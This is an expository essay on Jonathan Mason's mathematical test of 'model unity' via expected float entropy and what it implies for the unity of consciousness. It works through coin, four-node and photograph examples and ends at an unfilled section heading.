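# Testing whether a divided system has one internal model, and what that says about the unity of experience

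## The question and its basic terms

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at any one moment belong together. Someone looking at a garden sees its left and right sides in one continuous view, even though signals from the two sides go to different halves of the brain. If a friend looks at the same garden, there are two views, and neither person has both. Philosophers have written about this unity for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts that Descartes could find no parts in his own mind and concluded that the mind is not made of matter, since anything material has parts. Most scientific work on the subject starts with the brain instead, and looks for some feature of it that could account for the unity.

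A list of a system's parts does not settle whether it has one experience or several. A brain has two hemispheres with nerve fibres running between them, but two people in a room also make up a system, with light and sound passing between them. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Mason (2021) imagines a single "Alice and Bob system" and admits that it sounds ridiculous to need a theory to show that Alice and Bob have separate experiences. But suppose that one or two synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells signal, connected their brains, or that millions did. How many would it take, and which ones, before there was an experience that took in both brains?

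Ordinary brains raise the same puzzle. Christina Santhouse had one hemisphere removed at age eight, and later earned a master's degree and started a family. Mason takes her case to show that a normal brain is really two connected brains. That conclusion may be premature, because her remaining hemisphere had years to adapt, and its later abilities are weak evidence about what either half of an intact brain could experience alone. Still, the case makes it less obvious that a brain is one thing and a pair of brains is two. Mason examines the activity of the whole system to work out whether one model describes it best, or a separate model for each part.

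### What "unity" can mean

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, define the sense of unity that matters most here. A state is conscious in their sense if there is "something it is like" to be in it, meaning that it feels some way to the person who has it. Two such states are *phenomenally unified* when having them together also feels some way. In their example, a person who looks at a book while in pain has an experience of each, and also a joint experience that includes both. If the same holds for everything the person is experiencing, then the person has one total experience that includes all the others.

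Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible but not certain that the experiences of one subject at one time must always be unified in this way. The claim is substantial because, although anyone who is in state A and in state B is trivially in the state "A and B", it does not trivially follow that being in "A and B" feels like anything. Some philosophers deny that there is a total experience. Christopher Hill, for example, reports that he cannot find one by introspection however hard he tries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

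Two experiences have *access unity* when their contents are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Someone who sees a book and feels a pain, for example, can mention both together, or look in the book for a remedy. Access unity can fail in ordinary circumstances. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. After the grid had vanished, a tone indicated which row the viewers should report. On average they got 3.3 of that row's four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they got only 4.5 of the twelve. Each row seems to have been available for report, but not all three together.

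Bayne and Chalmers see no reason here to think that phenomenal unity had failed as well. Whether the letters looked sharp or hazy, there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid. They also allow that the viewers may have had access to all the letters at first and lost some while reporting the others. Either way, the example shows a problem for any test of unity in living people, including split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres. Reports and actions are direct evidence of access, but inferring what the person experiences takes a further argument.

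Two experiences have *subject unity* when the same subject has them at the same time. All of a person's current experiences are therefore subject unified by definition, so the notion explains very little. Saying that Alice's view and Bob's are separate because Alice and Bob are two people only repeats the fact in question. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) uses this point against their thesis, arguing that they never specify what a subject is and that every plausible definition would make the thesis trivially true. A useful test should therefore not require knowing in advance how many subjects there are.

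Phenomenal unity may also not be the same thing within one sense as it is between senses. The usual illustrations are visual. Mason quotes one from integrated information theory, a rival mathematical theory of consciousness, which says that seeing the word "SONO" in the middle of a page is more than seeing "SO" on one half-page and "NO" on another. He then quotes the philosopher Wanja Wiese's objection that this illustration does not carry over to the other senses. Sight and sound do not join seamlessly the way the halves of the visual field do, and it is easy to imagine a sound with no visible object. A person staring at a blank wall finds no border between left and right, but is hardly ever unsure whether a sensation is a sight or a touch. The unity of the visual field may therefore be a poor guide to the unity of a whole experience.

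If a mathematical test finds one model for the visual field and two for sight and hearing, Wiese's objection implies that this need not count against the test, which may be detecting the tighter kind of unity that only the visual field has. Mason welcomes this implication. But "two models" then no longer means "two separate experiences", because people see and hear things together.

### Two coins

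Comparing models requires a description of the system that does not already contain the answer. Mason starts from a finite set of *nodes*, each of which can be in one of a few states. A node in a brain might be a single neuron or a group of neurons, much as the useful units of a digital recording are bytes rather than single bits. A *system state* gives the state of every node. If there are *n* nodes with *m* possible states each, there are *m*ⁿ system states, so two coins have 2² = 4. The *joint distribution* gives the probability of each system state.

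Someone tosses two fair coins separately, then glues them edge to edge so that they always land the same way up, and tosses them as one piece.

| System state | Tossed separately | Glued together |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Someone who could see only one of the coins would never notice the glue, since each coin comes up heads half the time whether or not they are glued. The glue changes only the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of states occurs.

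The separate coins are *independent*: the probability of each pair of outcomes is the product of the probabilities of the two outcomes, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. *Mutual information* measures how far a system is from this. It is the average number of bits that the state of one part gives about the state of the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For the separate coins, every fraction inside the logarithm is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum. For the glued coins, two terms remain, each equal to 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1/2, so the mutual information is one bit. This is because looking at one coin shows which of two equally likely ways the other landed. The calculation does not depend on what makes the coins match. Two thermometers on the same wall have high mutual information even though they are not connected, because the same air warms both.

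Mason's idea of when to use one model or several depends on a regular pattern across the parts, which is a more specific requirement than high mutual information. Two panels of lamps illustrate the difference. Each lamp has four levels of brightness, and neighbouring lamps on each panel tend to be about equally bright. If the right panel copies the left, the rule that related lamps have similar brightness holds both within each panel and between them. If the right panel instead follows the left through a scrambled code, in which "off" on the left means "medium" on the right, and so on, the left panel still completely determines the right, so the mutual information is as high as before. But the rule no longer holds between the panels, and redefining "similar" to make it hold there would break it within them.

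A *relational model* consists, roughly, of two tables, one for how strongly each pair of nodes is related and one for how alike each pair of node states is. The idea to be tested is that a system calls for one such model if the joint activity of its parts is regular, and several if the parts vary independently. Mason argues informally that when there is regularity across the parts, a single model fits better because it has extra entries for the relationships between nodes in different parts. When the parts are independent, these entries can make the fit worse, since there is no stable relationship for them to record. And if the parts are doing different things, a model that suits one may suit another badly. Mason says that a system has *model unity* when the best single model for the whole does at least as well as any division into parts, each with its own best model. The division is only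 a way of viewing the nodes, and the system is not physically cut.

### From models to experience

So far this is a claim about models. A meteorologist might find that one model covers two weather stations in the same valley, and that stations on different continents need separate models, without supposing that any station has experiences. We need a further premise to infer what a system experiences from the best model of it.

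Mason's fundamental postulate for the theory is that if experience is some interpretation of a system's states, it is the one with the lowest expected entropy among the infinitely many possible interpretations. In the mathematics, a relational model represents the interpretation.

An example from an earlier paper, *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data* (Mason, 2012), helps explain interpretation. It describes a library of compact discs with no information about the order in which to read their bits. The standard player plays one disc as Beethoven and another as Elgar, but a player that reads the bits in a different order might play the first as Mozart and the second as white noise. A single disc is almost meaningless, because so many players would produce structured sound from it. A large library rules out nearly all of these players, because few of them would produce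 structured sound from every disc. Similarly, Mason thinks a brain state has meaning only against the background of the other states typical of that brain. One can extend the example to a divided system. If every disc carried two unrelated recordings, one on each half, there would be little point in looking for a player that combined both halves into a single tune.

Entropy here measures how unexceptional a state looks under a given interpretation. It is the logarithm of the number of possible states that would look at least as orderly, so a low value means that few states would. "Expected" means averaged over the states the system tends to be in, weighted by their probability. The averaging matters because the interpretation has to stay the same from one state to the next. Mason notes that when someone looks at a Jackson Pollock painting, the geometry of the visual field does not rearrange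 itself to make the splashes look smooth. An interpretation on which every colour is equally similar to every other is not selected either, because all states look equally orderly under it, which makes the entropy as high as it can be.

Mason argues for the postulate by pointing out that experience is strikingly smooth, free of needless breaks and crackles. He thinks theorists have overlooked this because they attribute the smoothness to the outside world, and he replies that people also dream, with their eyes closed, of places they have never seen. He adds that extreme points, such as a minimum, often turn out to be special in science. The point about dreams does suggest that a brain can produce orderly experience without current sensory input. It is far from enough to show that the lowest entropy determines what the experience is like, since an interpretation with slightly higher entropy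 would presumably be smooth too. Mason leaves others to judge whether the postulate is self-evident, and his calculations assume it.

The postulate also allows that a system may have to meet other requirements to be conscious, so the weather stations are not a counterexample. It is about what an experience is like and does not explicitly cover when two experiences are had together. If a system does best with two models, the postulate yields two interpretations. Mason says that this ought to indicate disunity of consciousness, unless the unity comes from a higher level, where a further model relates whole objects, sounds or words. Sight and hearing would need that exception to count as unified, but it presumably should not apply to Alice and Bob.

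### How the theory developed

The theory goes back to the 2012 paper, in which Mason used relations that either held or did not, introduced the first version of his entropy measure, and recovered the layout of a five-by-five grid of points from their brightness in 105 everyday photographs. He already presented it as an answer to the question of how separate brain regions could give rise to one experience. His 2015 preprint, *Quasi-Conscious Multivariate Systems*, replaced the yes-or-no relations with strengths between 0 and 1. It also contained the first comparison of a joined system with its parts, with two people's brains as an obvious case of what he called privacy. The 2021 paper turned that comparison into the definition of model unity, stated the postulate, and tried the definition on slightly larger systems, using samples from photographs in place of brain recordings. In his Oxford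 talk *Expected Float Entropy Minimisation*, Mason describes the aim as explaining the content of consciousness "up to relationship isomorphism", meaning the pattern of relations among experiences, such as red being closer to orange than to green. It is one of many scientific theories of consciousness. *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* puts the number at 39 or more, based on a list that Mason compiled.

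## How the test works, on a system of four nodes

To decide between one model and several, Mason compares the lowest expected float entropy that a single relational model can reach on the whole system with the lowest total that separate models can reach on its parts. For four nodes, a reader can do most of the arithmetic by hand, and the result depends on a choice that is easy to overlook.

### Two tables and a distance

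Suppose a system has *n* nodes, each with *m* possible states. Its relational model has two tables, R and U. The entry R(i,j) is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly nodes i and j are related, and U(v,w) is the same for node states v and w. Both tables are symmetric, and every node and every state is related to itself with strength 1. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers to choose in R and m(m − 1)/2 in U. With four nodes and three states per node, there are six in R and three in U.

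R is about nodes and U is about states, so comparing them takes a further step. Write f(i) for the state of node i when the whole system is in state f. Looking up the current states of every two nodes in U produces a third table:

U_f(i,j) = U(f(i), f(j))

In words, U_f records how alike the states of nodes i and j are at the moment. It has the same rows and columns as R, so the two can be compared entry by entry, and Mason usually measures the distance between them by adding up the differences:

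d(R, U_f) = Σ |R(i,j) − U_f(i,j)|

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes. The distance is small when strongly related nodes are in similar states and weakly related nodes are in dissimilar ones. So if R(i,j) is low, finding i and j in the same state makes the fit worse. Two independent nodes will sometimes be in similar states and sometimes not, so no value of R(i,j) suits all of their states. This is why entries between independent parts can make a single model worse.

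For example, suppose that a system has two nodes with states *a* and *b*, and that R(1,2) = 0.9 and U(a,b) = 0.2. When both nodes are in state *a*, U_f(1,2) is 1, which differs from R(1,2) by 0.1. When one is in *a* and the other in *b*, the difference is 0.7. The model therefore fits matching states better than mismatched ones. (The distances are really 0.2 and 1.4, because the sum includes both (1,2) and (2,1), but the doubling affects every state equally.)

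### Float entropy

The float entropy of a system state depends on how many possible states fit the model at least as well as it does:

fe(R,U,f) = log₂ #{ g : d(R, U_g) ≤ d(R, U_f) }

Here # means "the number of", and g ranges over all *m*ⁿ system states. If no other state fits as well as f, the count is 1 and the float entropy is 0 bits. If every state fits at least as well, the float entropy is log₂ *m*ⁿ = n log₂ m, its highest possible value. The float entropy depends only on how the states rank by fit, not on the sizes of the gaps between them.

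In his 2012 paper, Mason explained this quantity in terms of a sender and a receiver. The receiver knows the relations but has no list of the system's typical states. To identify a state that fits the relations well, the sender only has to pick it out from the few that fit equally well or better. He gave an example with four nodes of two states each, so 16 system states, of which three were typical. Under the relation determined by these three, identifying one of them took 2.06 bits on average. Under a relation determined by a different set of three, it took 3.87 bits, nearly the 4 bits needed to pick out one of 16 states without any relation. Even the best-fitting of the three took one bit, because a relation of that early kind depends on which nodes are in the same state but not on which state that is, so the system state with every node switched fitted equally well.

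The expected float entropy is the average over system states, weighted by their probabilities P(f):

EFE(R,U) = Σ P(f) fe(R,U,f)

The probabilities are usually unknown, so Mason averages the float entropy over a set of observations of the system. He then looks for the R and U that minimize this average.

The words "at least as well" in the definition prevent an empty model from scoring best. An empty model, in which everything is equally related to everything else, has 1 in every entry of both tables, which puts all system states at distance 0. Because the count includes ties, it always takes in all *m*ⁿ states, and the EFE is as high as it can be. If the definition counted only states that fit *better*, the count would always be zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no model could beat the empty one. Mason (2019), in *From Learning to Consciousness*, notes that the "less than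 or equal to" sign avoids such trivial solutions.

The same rule gives single nodes a high float entropy. A node on its own has only one relation, the one with itself, and that is always 1 in both tables. All of its states therefore fit perfectly, and each has a float entropy of log₂ m, however predictable the node is. A two-state node that spends 99 per cent of its time in one state still has a float entropy of one bit. Any division of a system that leaves a node by itself must count the full log₂ m for that node.

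Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, restates the theory and points out that Mason's main paper on it does not discuss whether a best model exists or is unique. A lowest EFE exists because the counts are whole numbers between 1 and *m*ⁿ, so the average can take only finitely many values. But many models can share it, because a slight change to one entry often leaves the ranking of the states unchanged. Kleiner also shows that if exchanging certain nodes or node states leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the same exchange in a best model produces another best model. In an extreme case from 2015, Mason took five nodes with four states each and gave all 1,024 system states the same probability. His search stopped in its first round because many models had tied.

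These ties do not affect the test for model unity, which uses only the lowest value, not the model that achieves it. They are more of a problem for the claim that the best model is the system's interpretation, since a system with many very different best models has no definite interpretation.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

A partition divides the nodes into two or more parts that do not overlap. For each part, Mason finds the lowest EFE that any model of that part can reach. He adds these up and subtracts the lowest EFE of the whole:

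μ(partition) = Σ (minimum EFE of each part) − (minimum EFE of the whole)

A negative μ means that the separate models do better than the single one. The number M is the lowest μ that any partition gives:

M = min μ(partition), over all partitions

The system has model unity if and only if M ≥ 0, so a tie counts in favour of the single model. Mason interprets a positive M as the strength of a system's model unity, but does not assume it measures how conscious the system is.

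It may not be obvious that a sum over parts is comparable with a figure for the whole. The reason is that adding logarithms amounts to multiplying counts. If 3 states of one part and 5 states of another fit their models at least as well as the current ones do, then 3 × 5 = 15 states of the whole system pass on both parts at once. Mason uses this to write μ in another form:

μ = Σ P(f) log₂ (N_parts(f) / N_whole(f))

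N_parts(f) is the number of system states that fit every part's own model at least as well as f does, and N_whole(f) is the number that fit the single model at least as well as f does. Comparing the two counts is fair as long as both draw on the same set of possible states.

If M is negative, the partition that produced it shows where to divide the system. Each part with more than one node has model unity itself, because otherwise dividing that part again would have given a lower total, and the partition would not have been the best one.

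### Four nodes by hand

Mason published the first example of a system that does better with separate models in 2015, and remarked that such examples are not easy to find among small systems. It has four nodes and three node states, which are here called *a*, *b* and *c*. Nodes 1 and 2 only ever use *a* and *b*, and nodes 3 and 4 only ever use *a* and *c*. The data start from five observations of each pair:

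| | Observations |
|---|---|
| Nodes 1 and 2 | aa, ab, ba, ba, bb |
| Nodes 3 and 4 | aa, ac, ca, cc, cc |

Each observation of the first pair then occurs once with each observation of the second, so there are 25 observations of the whole system and the two pairs are exactly independent.

A model of nodes 1 and 2 has one entry to choose in R, R(1,2), and one in U, U(a,b). U_f(1,2) is 1 when the nodes match (*aa* or *bb*) and U(a,b) when they differ (*ab* or *ba*). The model therefore cannot distinguish *aa* from *bb*, or *ab* from *ba*. It can only rank the matching states above the differing ones, or the reverse.

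The nodes differ in three of the five observations, so the best model puts the mismatched states first. Setting both R(1,2) and U(a,b) to 0.5 does this. Each mismatched state then shares its place with one other and costs log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The matched states come last, so all four states fit at least as well as they do, and they cost log₂ 4 = 2 bits each. The average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 bits

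Ranking the matched states first would give 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 bits, and ranking all four equally would give 2 bits, so 1.4 bits is the minimum.

Nodes 3 and 4, by contrast, match in three of their five observations, so the best model ranks matched states first, with R(3,4) = 1. The sum is the same as before, and this pair also comes to 1.4 bits. The two parts therefore total 2.8 bits.

For the whole system, Mason tried four million randomly chosen models and ran a systematic search. He reports a minimum above 3 bits. On these figures, μ is below −0.2 for this partition, so M is negative and the system does not have model unity. That seems right for two unrelated pairs of nodes.

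### Which states to count

The figure of 2.8 bits assumes that each node has only the two states its pair actually uses. Each pair then has 2² = 4 possible states, and the two pairs together have 4 × 4 = 16. But the figure for the whole system counts all three states of each node, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible states, so the parts are evaluated over far fewer states than the whole.

The comparison can be redone with all three states allowed everywhere. This calculation does not appear in Mason's papers. Each pair now has nine possible states instead of four. For nodes 1 and 2, the best ranking still puts *ab* and *ba* first, at 1 bit each. Next come the matched states, but there are now three of them, because *cc* fits exactly as well as *aa* and *bb* even though it never occurs. So five states fit at least as well as a matched one, and the pair costs

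0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.53 bits

For nodes 3 and 4, the extra state changes which ranking is best. Putting the matched states first would cost 0.6 × log₂ 3 + 0.4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.88 bits. It is now cheaper to put *ac* and *ca* first, although they are the less common group, because there are only two of them:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.79 bits

The two parts together now cost 1 + log₂ 5 ≈ 3.32 bits.

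A single model can do better than that. One that does has these entries:

| R | | U | |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(1,2) | 0.98 | U(a,b) | 0.98 |
| R(3,4) | 0.88 | U(a,c) | 0.88 |
| R(1,3) and R(1,4) | 0.42 | U(b,c) | 0 |
| R(2,3) and R(2,4) | 0.444 | | |

Under this model, *bacc* fits best of all 81 states and scores 0 bits. It is also the most common state, with four of the 25 observations. Of the observed states, *aaaa* fits worst. It occurs once, and 49 states fit at least as well, so it scores 5.61 bits. Averaged over all 25 observations, the EFE is 3.13 bits. The true minimum could be a little lower, but 3.13 bits is enough to give the partition into two pairs a μ of at least +0.19.

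None of the thirteen remaining partitions supports separate models. Those that leave two or more nodes by themselves need at least 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits for those nodes. Those with one lone node need 1.58 bits for it and at least 1.57 for the other three, or at least 3.15 in total. The two other ways of pairing the nodes need nearly 4 bits. So with three states allowed throughout, the system *does* have model unity, which is the opposite of Mason's conclusion.

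Another option is to use the shorter list on both sides by allowing each node only the two states it visits. The whole system then has 16 possible states, and the same model takes only 2.35 bits.

| States allowed | Nodes 1 and 2, plus nodes 3 and 4 | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Two for each pair, three for the whole | 2.80 bits | more than 3 bits |
| Three throughout | 3.32 bits | at most 3.13 bits |
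| Each node's own two | 2.80 bits | at most 2.35 bits |

In the last row, the single model beats the partition shown, but a different partition, which groups node 1 with node 3 and node 2 with node 4, is better than either. Nodes 1 and 3 have only *a* in common, so their four possible states, *aa*, *ac*, *ba* and *bc*, each have a different entry in U. A model can therefore distinguish all four and rank them from most to least probable, which takes 0.94 bits. The same is true of nodes 2 and 4, so the total is 1.88 bits. No single model can match this, since even a perfect ranking of all 16 states by probability would take 2.26 bits. By this measure the system lacks model unity, but the partition that shows this groups nodes that are independent of each other.

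The example is poor evidence that the test can find the real divisions in a system, because the three ways of counting give three different results from the same 25 observations. In the last one, the winning parts are those whose states are easiest for U to tell apart, and dependence between the nodes has no effect on the result.

In 2021, Mason wrote that if a part uses fewer states than the whole, one should perhaps use the smaller range instead of the full one to calculate the part's EFE. He called this "a rather contrived situation" for systems with comparable nodes, and noted that it does not arise in any of the 2021 paper's examples. It does arise in the 2015 example, and it could also arise with brain regions that use different repertoires of activity. Someone applying the test to those regions would have to decide which range to use before knowing the result.

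Mason also concluded that systems of four nodes are too small. He says M usually comes out at zero or more because the models of the parts have so few entries that they are very weak. The arithmetic above supports this. Any partition of four nodes either leaves a node alone, which carries the highest possible penalty, or makes two pairs, whose models have only one entry each in R. A single model of all four nodes has six. When all three states are allowed, this advantage is large enough to produce model unity in a system whose halves are independent. Six nodes can divide into two groups of three, each with three entries in R. Mason found that this makes a big difference, and in his six-node experiments two independent halves did come out as separate.

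### Finding the minimum

With four nodes, one can find the best model of a pair by listing the rankings. Larger systems need a computer search, for which Mason has used two methods.

The first is an iterative grid search, which his earlier papers call a binary search. In the version Mason described in 2015, every entry starts at 0.5. The program tries every combination of moving each entry up or down by 0.25 and keeps the one with the lowest EFE. It then halves the step and repeats until several combinations tie for the lowest value. Each round tests 2^(n(n−1)/2 + m(m−1)/2) models. For five nodes with five states, that is 2²⁰, or about a million models per round, and the whole search can test more than ten million. Finding some of the minima in the 2021 paper took over 30 million EFE evaluations.

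The second method is Nelder–Mead, a general optimisation technique from 1965. Six nodes with four states have 21 entries to choose, so each model can be treated as a point in 21-dimensional space. Nelder–Mead starts with 22 such points, which form the corners of a simplex, the 21-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. At each step, it replaces the corner with the highest EFE by another point, usually in the direction of the centre of the remaining corners. Mason describes it as much more efficient than the grid search but sometimes less reliable, and he ran both wherever a result might be misleading.

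A search can miss the minimum and return a value that is too high, but it cannot return one that is too low. Missing the minimum for a part makes μ too high, so the system looks more unified than it is, while missing it for the whole makes μ too low. The second error is probably more likely, because the model of the whole has more entries to get right. For six nodes with four states, it has 21 entries, compared with nine for the model of a three-node half.

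In one case in the 2015 paper, the grid search missed the minimum. To check whether the results depend on the distance measure, Mason replaced the sum of the differences with the largest single difference. For a five-node system, the search then returned a model with an EFE of 5.306 bits, but the model he had already found with the original distance gave 5.274 bits under the new one. An error of 0.03 bits is small next to the margins in the six-node experiments, which are around half a bit or more, but it would matter for a system whose M was close to zero.

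The examples are so small mainly because these searches take so much computing time. Mason estimates that calculating a single EFE value takes about C × |T| × *m*ⁿ seconds, where |T| is the number of observations and C is typically about a millionth or a ten-millionth. The time is proportional to the number of observations but exponential in the number of nodes, because float entropy requires a count over all possible system states. Each additional four-state node makes the count four times as long. With C at a ten-millionth, one EFE value for 20 such nodes and 400 observations would take more than a year on a single processor, and a search needs many values. The grid search also has to test more models as nodes are added. Going from six nodes to seven adds six entries to R, which multiplies the number of models in each round by 64.

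For the 2021 paper, Mason made the calculation much faster by sorting all the system states by distance before counting. The list of states still grows exponentially, but the work is easy to divide among many processors. He expects that machine learning could also approximate EFE quickly.

The number of partitions also grows quickly with the number of nodes. The number of ways to divide *n* nodes into groups is the Bell number B_n, which includes the case where all the nodes stay together. It is 15 for four nodes, 203 for six, 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for 20. Small systems are still manageable, because the same group appears in many partitions and needs only one search. Six nodes form 63 groups, including the whole system. Six of these are single nodes, whose cost is known in advance, so 57 searches cover all 203 partitions. But the number of groups roughly doubles with each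 new node, and the counting for each group grows exponentially with its size.

### The comparison with Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, is the average number of bits needed to identify a system's state for someone who knows the probabilities:

H = −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f)

Conditional entropy is the average number of bits still needed to specify the state after learning something else that bears on it. Mason points out that expected float entropy can be read similarly, as the average amount of information needed to specify the state beyond what the tables R and U provide.

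But float entropy counts a state that never occurs the same as a common one. Probability affects only how much each state contributes to the average. This is why the range of node states mattered so much in the four-node example. Adding a third state that nodes 1 and 2 never take raises their minimum EFE from 1.4 to 1.53 bits, while their Shannon entropy stays at 1.92 bits.

One can try to bring the two closer by weighing the states in the count. Let A_f be the set of states that fit the model at least as well as f, and let P(A_f) be their total probability. In both 2015 and 2019, Mason considered the sum

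Σ P(f) log₂ ( P(A_f) / P(f) ) = H + Σ P(f) log₂ P(A_f)

If all states are equally probable, P(A_f)/P(f) is the number of states in A_f, and the sum equals EFE. In 2021, Mason tried using the sum in place of EFE, but found that it behaved like EFE only when the probabilities were close to uniform, which they usually are not. He tried several other substitutes, and none worked well enough.

Nodes 1 and 2 of the four-node example show how the substitute can go wrong. These nodes differ in 60 per cent of observations, so the model with the lowest EFE ranks mismatched states first. With that model, the second term of the Shannon-like sum is 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 ≈ −0.44, and the total is 1.92 − 0.44 = 1.48 bits. With the opposite model, which ranks matched states first, the second term is 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ −0.53, and the total is 1.39 bits. The sum is lower for the opposite model because the states it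 ranks first have a smaller total probability. Minimising the sum would therefore select the model that fits the less common states, which is close to the opposite of what the theory needs.

The test can also use conditional entropy in the strict sense. For this, Mason gives a procedure that uses R and U to sort the system states into classes. It takes the most probable state that has no class yet, groups it with all the other unassigned states that fit the model at least as well, and repeats until every state has a class. The conditional entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify the state once its class is known. For nodes 1 and 2, the model that ranks mismatched states first produces two classes, {*ab*, *ba*} and {*aa*, *bb*}, and a conditional entropy of 0.95 bits. Under the opposite model, the most probable state, *ba*, is among the worst-fitting, so all four states fall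 into one class and the conditional entropy is the full 1.92 bits. This version therefore selects the same model as EFE.

It would also remove the difficulty with ranges, since states with zero probability do not affect conditional entropy. Mason had no results with it yet in 2019, and the 2021 definition of model unity went back to counting every possible state.

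## Six points sampled from one photograph

After finding four nodes too few, Mason used six in all four of his 2021 experiments. In the first, the nodes were points in the same photograph, so a sensible test should find that a single model fits best. The experiment used 410 digital photographs of everyday scenes.

He removed the colour from each photograph, raised the contrast and reduced the picture to four shades: black, dark grey, light grey and white. He then recorded the shade at the same six points in every photograph. The points form two rows of three, with nodes 1 to 3 on top and nodes 4 to 6 below. Each photograph therefore gives one observation of a system with 4⁶ = 4,096 possible states.

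The best single model had an EFE of 5.53207 bits, out of a possible 12, so for a typical photograph about 46 of the 4,096 states fit the model at least as well as the one observed. Mason calculated μ for all 202 partitions of the six nodes, and the lowest value was M = 0.441. The best set of separate models came to about 5.97 bits, more than the single model, so the system has model unity. On average, those separate models admit about 36 per cent more states than the single model.

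### The grid and the greys

The search had no information about where the points were or which shades were lighter. It had only the combinations of shades that occurred in the photographs. The model it found still reproduces the layout of the points, as the entries in R show:

| Position of the two points | Entries in R |
|---|---|
| Side by side | 0.878 to 0.991 |
| One above the other | 0.939 to 0.996 |
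| Diagonal neighbours | 0.742 to 0.843 |
| Two ends of a row | 0.730 and 0.833 |
| Opposite corners | 0.686 and 0.736 |

Seven of the 15 pairs are direct neighbours, and they have the seven highest values. A random ranking would do this once in 6,435 times. U also recovers the order of the greys. Neighbouring shades have values between 0.42 and 0.48, shades two steps apart have 0.09 and 0.24, and black and white have 0.00003. A random ranking of these six values would match that order this well once in 60 times.

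All the entries in R are fairly high, so the model fits best when the points have similar shades. The four states in which all six points match take only 2 bits each, while a chequerboard of black and white takes close to 12. This suits photographs, where uniform patches of sky or wall are common and chequerboards are rare. When the shade changes somewhere among the six points, two neighbours are more likely than two distant points to be on the same side of the change, which is presumably why neighbours have the highest values in R.

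The one unexpected value is 0.833, for nodes 4 and 6 at the two ends of the bottom row. Nodes 1 and 3, equally far apart in the top row, have a value of 0.730. Mason attributes the link between nodes 4 and 6 to a sample that was a little too small.

Mason's drawing of the model as a network also depends on where he sets the threshold for a strong link. In 2021 he set it at 0.87, just low enough to include the link between the neighbouring nodes 2 and 3. The threshold of 0.9 from his earlier papers would have excluded it. The ranking of the pairs is better evidence because it needs no threshold. It also agrees with his 2015 paper, in which he fitted a model to five points in 200 photographs and the five neighbouring pairs had the five highest values.

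### How much weight 0.441 can bear

Even if the single model gets the grid right, its lead over the separate models could be due to chance. The single model has 21 free values, while the two three-node models have 18 between them. Mason fitted the models to the 410 photographs and then scored them on the same photographs. This allows overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the sample along with the real patterns, and a model with more free values can usually fit more accidents. Statisticians often correct for this by penalizing each extra free value or by scoring the models on data not used to fit them, but the definition of μ includes neither correction.

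Random data give an idea of how large accidental gains can be. In the 2015 paper, Mason chose 200 states of a five-node system at random, so there was no pattern to find. The search still found a model with an EFE 0.62 bits below the average for randomly chosen models. Nearly all of this gain must have come from accidents of the sample, and a second random sample led to a very different model. The corresponding gain for 200 real photographs was 4.26 bits, so the patterns in photographs are far stronger than noise, but the 0.62-bit gain from random data is still larger than M.

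This does not mean that M is noise. μ is the difference between two fits, so chance effects that help both the single model and the separate ones largely cancel out. The single model's three extra values do not guarantee that it fits better, since it also has them on two independent halves and fits worse there. M is also the lowest of 202 estimates, so errors in the individual estimates tend to make it too low, which makes a positive result less likely.

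Mason gives no error bar for μ, which is an average over 410 photographs. If the values for single photographs had a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard error of μ would be about 0.1 bits, and 0.441 would be more than four standard errors above zero. The real standard deviation might be larger or smaller. Mason made the data public, so anyone could estimate the standard error by repeatedly refitting the models to random resamples of the photographs.

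The sign of M is therefore more reliable than its size. The size probably also depends on how far apart the sampled points are, because distant points in a picture are less related. The value 0.441 describes this sample of points, not how unified the photograph is, and still less how unified a visual field is.

### A test on new photographs

Mason had already tested in 2019 whether a fitted model carries over to new photographs. The system had nine points in a three-by-three grid and 262,144 possible states. He used 400 photographs to fit the model and another 200 to test it. A full search would have taken too long, so he fitted a model to five of the points and extended it to nine by symmetry, using the same value for every pair at the same spacing. R has 36 entries but only four different values: 0.953 for direct neighbours, 0.797 for diagonal ones, 0.734 for points two apart in a line,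 and 0.609 for all other pairs.

In each test photograph, he deleted the shades of four points chosen at random. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fill in four missing shades, and he chose the one with the lowest float entropy. This restored 2.65 of the four points on average. Filling in each point separately, with the shade most common there in the first 400 photographs, restored 1.4, and random guessing would restore one. The lowest-entropy choice restored all four points in 35 per cent of the photographs and none in 7.5 per cent.

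Mason also trained a small neural network on the same kind of task. The network got 8.13 of nine points right and the relational model got 7.65. Both scores include the five points that were never missing. The comparison is unfair to the relational model because the network's score includes the 400 photographs it was trained on.

The test is good evidence that R and U capture patterns that photographs share. The model's EFE was about 8.6 bits on the test photographs, slightly lower than on the ones used for fitting, so it shows no sign of overfitting. But this model has four different values in R and six in U, so it had less room to overfit than one with 21 free values.

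Mason also did not compare the single model with separate models for parts of the grid, which might have restored the missing points equally well. The completion test therefore supports the single model but does not test M. To test M directly, one could fit the single model and the separate models to half of the 410 photographs and calculate μ on the other half.

### From pixels to neurons

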